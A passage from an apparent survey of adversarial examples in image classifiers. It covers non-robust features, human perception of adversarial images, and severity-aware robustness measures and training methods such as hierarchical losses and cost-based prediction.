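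| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", so changing one breed to another doesn't count as a change of class. The alterations must therefore have contained evidence for quite different animals.

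Of the 203 classes listed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), 118 are dogs, so a network that always predicted "dog" might score about 58%. But the second network couldn't have learned to do this from the relabelled images, because the many dog pictures among them had other labels.

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why with the example of a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attack can shift this feature by at most 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", so a network could learn what cats look like from this small shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found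 that networks can gain a small amount of accuracy from such shifts.

If the rule instead turns every dog into a cat and every cat into a dog, the images labelled "cat" have a value of about −0.9 for this feature. A network that learned from visible features like this one would call ordinary cats dogs, so the second network's success must come from something else in the images.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

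Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

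A useful feature that fails the second test is "non-robust". It helps classify ordinary photographs, but a small alteration can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the labels, and doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that people can't interpret.

This helps explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same patterns, and an alteration that changes those patterns can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on images that had been altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

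They also tried to remove the non-robust patterns from the training set. For each photograph, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier had almost no resistance. The training images therefore partly determine how vulnerable a network is.

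These results make some adversarial mistakes look less arbitrary. When a network labels an altered dog "cat", it may be responding to patterns that accompany cats in ordinary photographs. The mistake is still severe by any measure of semantic distance, and a person sees only a dog.

### Adversarial images without useful patterns

An attack doesn't need such patterns to succeed. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran altered images to fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, continued to recognise the true class $y$. For a target class $t$, the attack minimises

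$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $L$ is the usual loss. The second term discourages changes that the other networks would also treat as evidence against the true class.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a fixed rule that moved each label one place down the list of classes. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, the results were:

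| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Makes a new network choose the same target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Second network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Second network gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows come from networks trained on the relabelled images and tested on ordinary photographs. The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned from the visible objects and gave them the wrong names, so its accuracy is below the 10% expected by chance.

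Even with PGD, the second network followed the visible objects more often than the hidden patterns. When Nakkiran instead limited the straight-line distance between the two images, the second network followed the hidden patterns more often, giving the correct class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3%. How much a network learns from the hidden patterns therefore depends on the attack.

Another experiment used images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could separate the two classes even if an attacker shifted every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. Overfitting caused this sensitivity, since the images contain no subtle patterns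 to exploit.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that useful patterns cause some adversarial images, so fixing flaws in the networks won't remove all adversarial images. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images didn't transfer and that a new network learned little from them, as their account of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls images that don't directly use predictive features "adversarial bugs".

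Eric Wallace also objected that the second network might just be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying could help the second network on ordinary photographs only if the copied features worked on them. Suppose a fairly accurate network labels a horse on a green background "frog". A new network trained on that label may learn to associate green with frogs, which is correct often enough to be useful.

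The example also shows that a predictive pattern can be visible to people. They can see a green background, but few would treat it as evidence of a frog. In other cases, people can't make out the pattern. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from their finest detail alone, even though that detail looks meaningless to people.

### Why adversarial training makes the wrong class visible

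Changes made to an image to fool an adversarially trained network often look like the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an ordinary classifier relies on many weak clues and a robust one on a single strong clue.

Suppose the class $y$ is 1 or −1. The strong clue equals $y$ 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ weak clues is random noise with an average of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will depend on that average.

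When the class is 1, an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03. The ordinary classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time, though the strong clue has hardly changed. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies only on the strong clue and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

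An attacker has to change the strong clue to fool the robust classifier. In photographs, strong clues are probably features such as outlines and large markings, which people use too. Tsipras and colleagues add that people ignore the small alterations used in adversarial training, so a network that learns to ignore them should become more like human vision.

Running PGD against an ordinary network produced a picture that looked like a noisy version of the original. When the network was adversarially trained, the altered picture gained features of another class and could often pass for a member of it.

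However, these alterations were very large. On Restricted ImageNet, the network had trained against changes of up to 0.005 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the pictures were made with changes of up to 0.25. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that alterations of this size can change what an image shows. If a dog picture has come to look like a turtle, "turtle" may no longer be a mistake. The comparison between networks is still informative, because equally large changes made with an ordinary network looked like noise. But the comparison doesn't show that people would see the wrong class at the small limits used in most robustness tests.

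Much of the other evidence comes from pictures of the loss gradient, which look like noise for an ordinary network but follow edges and other recognisable parts of the object for an adversarially trained one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about human-like vision in these networks rest mostly on such pictures, and that testing those claims would require human subjects.

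Later studies measured the effect but still relied on computed similarity. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with an independent estimate of which changes make an image more like a typical photograph. On CIFAR-10, the match improved as networks became more robust, up to a moderate level, and then declined. Very robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures also had poorer gradients and lower accuracy. More adversarial training therefore doesn't always bring a network closer to human perception.

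In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the relationship also works in the other direction. Training classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people made them more resistant to attacks.

### What people see in a brief glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether alterations that fool many networks also affect people. They altered each image to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They changed every pixel value by 32 on a scale of 255, enough for people to notice.

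The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some images were unaltered, and some were altered towards the other class in the pair. In a third group, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it. The flipped alteration had the same size and texture but little effect on networks. It changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two networks that hadn't been used to make the images.

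| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on altered than unaltered images | Less accurate on altered images than with flipped alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the alteration had no effect, about half of the participants in each row would be less accurate on the altered images. The last column is the better test because a flipped alteration makes the image noisier too.

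*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect for an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real alteration than with the flipped one.

A fall in accuracy could mean that the alteration hid important details of the true class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed images that fit neither answer, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. It was significant only when participants answered quickly.

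This is good evidence that some of the patterns networks use also influence people. But the participants had only two possible answers, and the photographs were on the screen for less than a tenth of a second. With no time limit, people generally still recognised the original object. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5% with the real alteration and 8.9% with the flipped one. They think the alteration may work partly by obscuring details, which would raise errors without making a cat look like a dog.

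### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone gave people unlimited time and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the label a machine had given each picture.

Five of the experiments used "fooling images" rather than altered photographs. Fooling images are synthetic patterns that networks confidently classify as objects, such as a set of crossed red lines labelled "baseball". They have no true class to compete with the machine's answer, so they are an easier test than a photograph of a beagle altered so that a network labels it a teapot.

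Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement instead. The table includes both, and the last column adjusts the average for guessing:

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Adjusted for guessing |
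|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits: choose among the 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
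| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The adjustment assumes that people either see the machine's class and choose it or see nothing useful and guess evenly. If $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ the chance rate, the share of trials in which they see the class is

$$s=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

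The first and third rows use the same 48 patterns. If people had seen the machine's class in 48% of trials, they would have picked it about half the time from the full list too, but they picked it only 10% of the time. Most of the agreement in the two-label test must therefore have come from clues that fit many classes, such as a colour that rules out one of the two labels.

Even when people had 48 labels to choose from, the machine's label was among their five most common answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance. The patterns contain some visible evidence for the machine's answer, though rarely enough to make it the obvious one.

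The two experiments with photographs and objects also used visible changes. The altered patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the wrong class, so someone who sees a small jaguar in the corner of a daisy picture may be right. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find a gibbon in a well-known panda picture in which every pixel has been changed very slightly.

They also doubt that participants truly recognised most of the images. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list.

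### When agreement falls to chance

Dujmović and colleagues objected first to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two images and disagreed on the other 46 counted as agreeing with it. So did half of those who matched it only once. About 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on at least half the images.

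A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement between humans and the machine. One of these, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns, and the most common human answer differed from the machine's for at least three-quarters of them.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with four labels, and varied the three alternatives to the machine's label. When the alternatives were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers picked labels for objects with similar visible features, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, a glowing orange curve labelled "volcano" could also suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

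That test is demanding because the researchers chose the alternatives by eye to be as confusing as possible. But the network had all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from and still assigned each pattern to its class with over 99% confidence. People could see the orange curve but couldn't tell from it that the answer was "volcano".

The choice of pattern mattered as much as the choice of labels. For each class, another group of participants picked the most and least convincing of five patterns that the network classified with equal confidence. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing patterns and below chance for the least convincing. A network's confidence therefore poorly predicts whether people can see the class.

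Two further experiments looked for images in which people could see nothing relevant. Participants agreed with the networks at chance level on both noise-like patterns made to fool digit classifiers and new static images made to fool two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. No individual static image produced agreement significantly above chance.

The last experiment used 20 patterns that fooled nearly all of ten networks. If transfer between networks meant an image contained clear evidence of the wrong class, people should have done better on these patterns, but with similar-looking alternatives they scored slightly below chance. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Networks can therefore share a pattern that people don't use.

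### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary adversarial photographs. They changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255 and set no time limit on viewing. Since anyone can recognise the object in such pictures, they showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class.

- In one experiment, the class was the photograph's own. People compared a cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks with one altered to look less like a cat.
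- In another, one version had an alteration towards a wrong class and the other had the same alteration flipped from left to right.
- In the third, the two versions had alterations towards two different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". People judged which looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others.

Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, and chance was 50%. On average, people chose the version the networks favoured about 53% to 55% of the time in the experiment with the photograph's own class, and about 55% to 57% of the time in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the alteration.

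The experiment with two wrong classes is the most convincing. People judged the same pairs of pictures under both questions, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain the result. The classes were also far apart in meaning: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. Altering a picture towards an unrelated class can therefore nudge human judgement towards that class too.

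The effect on people is very small, however. With changes of at most 2 out of 255, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time in this experiment, while a network that hadn't been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Adjusted for guessing, these figures are 4% and 71%. A very faint resemblance in every picture could produce that 4%, so it doesn't mean that people saw a cat in one picture out of 25. When participants classified single altered images, they made few mistakes even with changes of up to 16.

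Edges may explain part of the effect. In another experiment, people compared images altered using a convolutional network with images altered using a network based on self-attention, the method vision transformers use to compare parts of an image. They chose the self-attention version as more like the target class in about 60% to 63% of trials. The self-attention alterations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges. But the correlation was weak (0.16), so edges can't be the whole explanation.

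### Images that people can't tell apart

Some alterations are too small for anyone to notice, so people can't see the wrong class in them. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) studies pairs of images that a person can't tell apart but a classifier labels differently. In one example, MobileNetV2 labels one of two seemingly identical cat pictures "Persian" and the other "tabby". Kamberov contrasts this with an FGSM attack that changes the label from Labrador to Weimaraner, where people can easily see the change to the picture. Both mistakes are between similar classes, so whether people can see a change is a separate question from how far apart the two labels are in meaning.

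Kamberov argues that some classifiers can't avoid such pairs. Suppose a person notices a change in brightness only if it exceeds 10%. Brightness levels of 100 and 108 look the same, and so do 108 and 116, but 100 and 116 look different. However it is trained, a classifier that labels 100 "dark" and 116 "bright" must give 108 a different label from at least one of them, even though 108 looks the same as both.

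The general version sorts all images into groups. Two images are in the same group if a chain of images links them and each image in the chain looks identical to the next. If a classifier has more labels than there are groups, at least one group must contain images with different labels, and somewhere in that group two images that look identical will get different labels. A classifier with no more labels than groups could in principle avoid this.

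How much this argument matters for photographs depends on which images count. If any arrangement of pixels counts, a photograph of a beagle can fade gradually into one of a teapot, and every classifier must switch labels somewhere along the way. But most images in the middle would be blends of the two, for which neither label is clearly wrong. The argument doesn't show that the switch happens close to an ordinary photograph of a beagle.

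Kamberov also proves that if a classifier is accurate enough, every image it misclassifies looks identical to one it classifies correctly. The proof assumes that images that look identical always belong to the same true class, and that each image's look-alikes make up at least a minimum share of all images. If the classifier got all of an image's look-alikes wrong, it would make more mistakes than its accuracy allows.

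If an image's look-alikes made up one-thousandth of its class, the required accuracy would be more than 99.9% on every class. True look-alikes of a photograph are probably much rarer, which would raise the requirement further. Kamberov's argument is mathematical and includes no experiment on which photographs people can tell apart, so it doesn't establish how many real mistakes are of this kind.

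## Counting severity in robustness tests and training

An adversarial attack can make a classifier label a beagle "foxhound" by changing the image too slightly for anyone to notice. The fooling rate counts this as a success, just as it would if the new label were "fire truck". Researchers disagree about whether it should count both errors equally, and their answers affect which classifiers they call robust and which mistakes they train classifiers to avoid.

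### Whether a swapped dog breed is a successful attack

Researchers study adversarial attacks as a security threat, but Ozbulak and colleagues ask what separates a successful attack from a plausible mistake. They doubt that confusing two brown dog breeds matters as much as a self-driving car misreading a road sign. Zhao and colleagues would call an image adversarial only if its new label conflicts in meaning with the true one. Mopuri and colleagues worry that policy makers who see only a high fooling rate may think the classifier is cruder than it is, even if most of the label changes were between similar breeds.

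The case for counting every label change rests on stability. If two pictures look the same to a person but get different labels, something other than their visible content must have decided at least one of the labels, whether the wrong one is "foxhound" or "fire truck". Mopuri and colleagues grant that, from the perspective of robustness, all label changes should count equally. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* counts every wrong class because any error may do harm in a critical setting, and gives the example of one road sign recognised as another.

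Both sides use road signs as an example, but it suits the second side better. A stop sign and a speed limit sign are close together in any hierarchy of objects, so a count that leaves out confusions between close classes would leave out this one. The example supports counting consequences, which semantic distance tracks only sometimes. Similarly, confusing two dog breeds is a complete failure for an app that names breeds, even though the classes are close.

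Researchers can measure both how easily a faint change alters a classifier's answer (the fooling rate) and how much the new answer matters (its severity). A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Putting a cost on each error

A cost-weighted test assigns a cost $C(y,\hat y)$ to predicting $\hat y$ when the true class is $y$, with a cost of 0 for a correct answer, and adds up the costs over all images. Suppose that near errors cost 1 and distant errors cost 50, and that an attack produces these results on 100 images:

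| Model | Near errors | Distant errors | Fooling rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 80% | 472 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80% | 2,040 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30% | 1,010 |

Models A and B have the same fooling rate, but B's errors are more than four times as severe. Model C's much lower fooling rate makes it look far more robust than A, but its errors are about twice as severe.

The ranking depends on the penalty assigned to each kind of error. If the penalty for a distant error were 5 instead of 50, model A would total 112 and model C 110, and C's lead would grow at any lower penalty. Someone has to choose these penalties for each application, so it helps to show whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

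The choice of attack can matter even more. If the results in the table came from an untargeted attack, model A's eight distant errors show only how often the attack happened to end far from the true class. If an attacker who wanted distant errors could produce them on all 80 images for both models, each model's cost would rise to 4,000 and A's apparent advantage would disappear.

Shamsabadi and colleagues showed that this can happen on ImageNet, where repeated FGSM moved far more images out of their broad group when it targeted the least likely class.

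### Hierarchical adversarial robustness

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a test around this problem. They sort the classes into broad groups and call an altered image a hierarchical adversarial example if it meets four conditions:

- The classifier labelled the original image correctly.
- The alteration is imperceptible, which in practice means that it stays within a size limit.
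- The classifier gives the altered image a wrong class.
- The wrong class lies outside the true class's group.

The groups can come from WordNet, but Ma and colleagues note that a user can also design them around the errors that matter, so a stop sign could have its own group.

They first checked which classes a network predicts for images altered by an untargeted PGD attack. CIFAR-10's classes fall into two groups, animals and vehicles. An ordinary network's errors stayed in the right group 80.0% of the time under attack and 84.5% of the time on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five classes, the figures were 36.8% under attack and 33.7% on unaltered images. If errors were spread evenly over the other classes, 47% would stay in the right group on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100.

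The CIFAR-100 figures don't match the accuracies the paper reports for an ordinary network on the same dataset. Those accuracies imply that about 25% of errors stayed in the group under attack, compared with 35% without an attack. By this count, the attack did make the typical error more severe, though errors under attack still stayed in the group about six times as often as expected by chance.

Ma and colleagues conclude that an untargeted attack is as ineffective as no attack at causing errors outside the right group. This can be true only of the proportion of errors that fall outside the group, because the attack caused far more errors both inside and outside it. The share of images that the ordinary network put in the right group fell from 83% to 25%.

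Ma and colleagues' own attack searches directly for distant errors. It picks a class outside the true group and runs targeted PGD towards it. If that fails, it starts again with another such class, until it succeeds or has tried them all. A CIFAR-100 image has 95 possible targets, so at 200 steps each, the attack may need 19,000 steps per image. They therefore ran it on 1,000 random test images, and used the whole test set for the untargeted attack.

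The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for attacks that take 200 steps and change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The first column is ordinary accuracy on the 100 classes. The second is how often the predicted class was still in the right group under untargeted PGD, and the third is how often every attempt to move the image out of that group failed.

| Network and training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Right group, untargeted attack | Withstood group-leaving attack |
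|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary | 73.2% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Single network, adversarial | 58.6% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Single network, adversarial with distant targets | 64.7% | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| Single network, TRADES | 57.1% | 41.3% | 28.8% |
| Split network, ordinary | 63.5% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Split network, adversarial | 48.5% | 29.9% | 24.4% |
| Split network, TRADES | 46.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |

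TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its altered version.

The ordinary single network put a quarter of the images in the right group under the untargeted attack, but the group-leaving attack succeeded on every image. Ma and colleagues trained the network in the third row on attacks aimed at classes outside the true group. It did better than ordinary adversarial training under the untargeted attack but worse under the group-leaving attack, which is designed to cause severe errors. A researcher who used only the untargeted attack would therefore have chosen the defence that was weaker against severe errors.

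The two standard defences raised the share of images that withstood the group-leaving attack from zero to 24% and 29%, although neither defence uses the groups. This benefit may not extend to every kind of model, since the adversarially trained CLIP models in the study by Dong and colleagues had poor resistance to attacks on broader classes.

The split network is the paper's proposed defence. One network $G$ chooses among the 20 groups, and 20 more networks each choose among the five classes in one group. The probability of class $y$ in group $z$ is the product

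$$P(y\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

Training a separate network to choose the group should make that choice harder to attack. Ma and colleagues describe the gain over a single network as significant, but the table shows a gain of only 0.4 percentage points with adversarial training, or four images out of 1,000, and one image with TRADES. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 10 points in each case. Some of this loss may come from the networks' size, because the split design used 21 ResNet-10 networks and the single network was a much deeper ResNet-50.

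Even tests with the group-leaving attack can overestimate robustness. Ma and colleagues also attacked the ordinarily trained split network using only the network that chooses the group. This attack succeeded on every image with just 20 steps per target, while the 200-step attack on the whole system had failed on 3.3%. Failed attacks don't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack may exist.

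### A limit on alterations that takes meaning into account

Researchers can also make a robustness test account for meaning by changing which alterations a classifier has to withstand. The usual limit allows any change up to a set size, whatever its direction. Heavy noise may leave a photograph of a rose hip recognisable, while a change of the same size in another direction may turn it into a picture of something else, in which case the classifier would be wrong to keep its answer.

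Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure called Projected Displacement, or PD. It uses 50 representative training images from every other class. For an image $x$ and an alteration $\delta$, the measure is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert},$$

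where $\tilde x$ runs over the representative images. The top of the fraction is the distance that the alteration moves $x$ towards $\tilde x$, and the bottom is half the distance between them. A high value means that the alteration may really have changed what the picture shows, so the test excludes it. The classifier must keep its answer under every alteration with a value below the chosen limit.

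The weighted version, PD-W, multiplies the bottom of the fraction by a number $W(y,c)$ between 0 and 1, where $y$ is the true class and $c$ is the class of $\tilde x$:

$$W(y,c)=\big(\min\{W_{\text{pixels}},\,W_{\text{DreamSim}},\,W_{\text{WordNet}}\}\big)^2 .$$

This formula uses three distances between two classes: their WordNet distance, the average pixel distance between their images, and a distance from DreamSim, a model that its makers adjusted to match human judgements of visual similarity. Muthukumar and colleagues rescale each distance to run from 0 to 1 and take the smallest, so two classes count as close if any one measure puts them close together. A hen and an ostrich may look different, but they can still count as close because WordNet places both among the birds.

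In an invented example, one alteration moves a photograph of a foxhound a tenth of the way towards a photograph of a wolfhound, and another moves it a tenth of the way towards a fire truck. If we count only those directions, each alteration has a PD value of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the smallest distance is 0.5 for the wolfhound and 0.9 for the fire truck, the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, and the PD-W values are 0.8 and about 0.25. With a PD-W limit of 0.5, the classifier must still withstand the change towards the fire truck but not the one towards the wolfhound.

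Muthukumar and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks. They altered the images with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, then shrank or adjusted the alterations to meet both the new limits and the usual limit on pixel changes. The table shows the share of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Pixel limit only | With PD | With PD-W |
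|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% | 31% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% | 18% |

Excusing changes towards similar classes made almost no difference. Muthukumar and colleagues call this surprising and take it to mean that the classifiers can't tell even distant classes apart under attack. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because AutoAttack doesn't search for distant classes and the researchers applied the new limits only after it had finished. They acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular limit often give lower and more accurate figures.

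The test appears to be approximate, because three of the six classifiers have slightly lower accuracy with PD-W than with PD. An exact test could never give this result, since $W$ is never more than 1 and PD-W therefore allows only alterations that PD also allows.

PD is also an imperfect guide to whether an alteration changes what a picture shows. For one photograph of a lionfish, heavy noise has a PD of 0.51 and heavy snow a PD of 2.53, although the picture still shows a lionfish in both cases.

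### Training that penalises distant errors

If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for a photo of a beagle, the ordinary training loss is the same whether the other 0.9 goes to foxhound or fire truck. Bertinetto and colleagues tried two ways to change this.

Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a class into a series of choices. If $C^{(0)}$ is the true class, $C^{(1)}$ its parent in the hierarchy and so on up to the top, $C^{(h)}$, then the probability of the class is the product of the probabilities of each step down. The loss gives each step its own weight:

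$$L=-\sum_{l=0}^{h-1}\lambda_l\,\ln p\big(C^{(l)}\mid C^{(l+1)}\big).$$

Bertinetto and colleagues shrink the weights by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ for each step down from the top of the hierarchy, so choosing the right broad category matters more than choosing the right breed. When all the weights are equal, the loss reduces to the ordinary one.

Suppose a hierarchy has two steps, a choice between dogs and vehicles with weight 1 and a choice of breed with weight 0.5. The true class is "beagle", and the network gives it a probability of 0.1. If the network gives the other 0.9 to foxhounds, it has made the first choice correctly, and its loss is $0.5\times 2.30$, or 1.15. If it gives the 0.9 to fire trucks, its loss is 2.30. The ordinary loss is 2.30 in both cases.

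Soft labels keep the ordinary form of the loss but change the target. A beagle photograph usually has a target of 1 for "beagle" and 0 for everything else. With soft labels, class $A$ gets a share of the target in proportion to

$$e^{-\beta\,d(A,C)},$$

where $C$ is the true class and $d$ is the height of the two classes' lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree. Close relatives get more than distant ones. With a high $\beta$, such as 30, the target stays close to the usual one.

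With a low $\beta$ and many classes, the true class can lose nearly all of its share of the target. At $\beta=4$, even the most distant class gets $e^{-4}$ (0.018) times as much as the true class. The ImageNet subset that Bertinetto and colleagues used has 607 wrong classes, which together get at least 11 times as much as the true class, leaving it with at most 8% of the target. This helps explain why strong soft labels reduce accuracy so much.

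### Choosing the class with the least expected cost

Karthik and colleagues leave the training alone and change only how a network picks its answer. Their rule, known as conditional risk minimisation, is older than modern neural networks. It chooses the class

$$\hat y=\arg\min_k\sum_j C_{k,j}\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$ and $C_{k,j}$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $j$. They use the height of the lowest common ancestor as the cost.

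In this invented example, two dog breeds have a common ancestor of height 1, and a dog and a truck have one of height 3:

| Answer | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.40 | 3 × 0.60 = 1.80 |
| Beagle | 0.35 | 1 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.45 |
| Foxhound | 0.25 | 1 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.55 |

"Truck" is the most likely single class, but the picture probably shows a dog. The rule selects "beagle" because its expected mistake severity is lower, even though "beagle" is less likely to be right than "truck".

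Karthik and colleagues prove that the rule never changes the answer when the top class has a probability above 0.5. Suppose the top class $i$ has probability $p_i$, and the lowest ancestor it shares with some alternative has height $h$. If the true class is outside that ancestor, both answers are equally severe mistakes. Switching to the alternative raises the expected severity by $h\,p_i$ for the cases where $i$ is right, and lowers it by at most $h(1-p_i)$ for all others. If $p_i$ is above 0.5, the increase is larger than the decrease, so the rule keeps $i$. Modern networks often give their top class a probability above 0.5, so the rule changes few first answers.

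This guarantee depends on taking costs from a tree. Suppose a car's vision system gives "lamppost" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.1. If mistaking a pedestrian for a lamppost costs 50 and the opposite mistake costs 1, the expected cost is 5 for answering "lamppost" and 0.9 for answering "pedestrian". The rule then chooses "pedestrian", even though the network gives "lamppost" a much higher probability. Costs based on harm can therefore have a much larger effect than costs based on meaning.

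The rule also needs probabilities that match how often the network is right. On the ImageNet subset, Karthik and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.6% for ordinary training and 57% for soft labels with $\beta=4$. The soft-label gap was still 11% after a standard correction.

### Features that follow the hierarchy

Garg and colleagues wanted milder errors without more of them, so they trained the network's internal features to reflect the hierarchy. During training, their network has one classifier for each level of the hierarchy, and all of these share the same features. The total loss has four parts:

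- The ordinary loss applies only to the classifier for the narrowest classes.
- A consistency loss makes the classifiers agree across levels. If the narrow classifier gives "beagle" 0.5 and "foxhound" 0.3, the classifier above it should give their shared parent about 0.8.
- A margin loss pushes apart the predictions for images from different broad categories.
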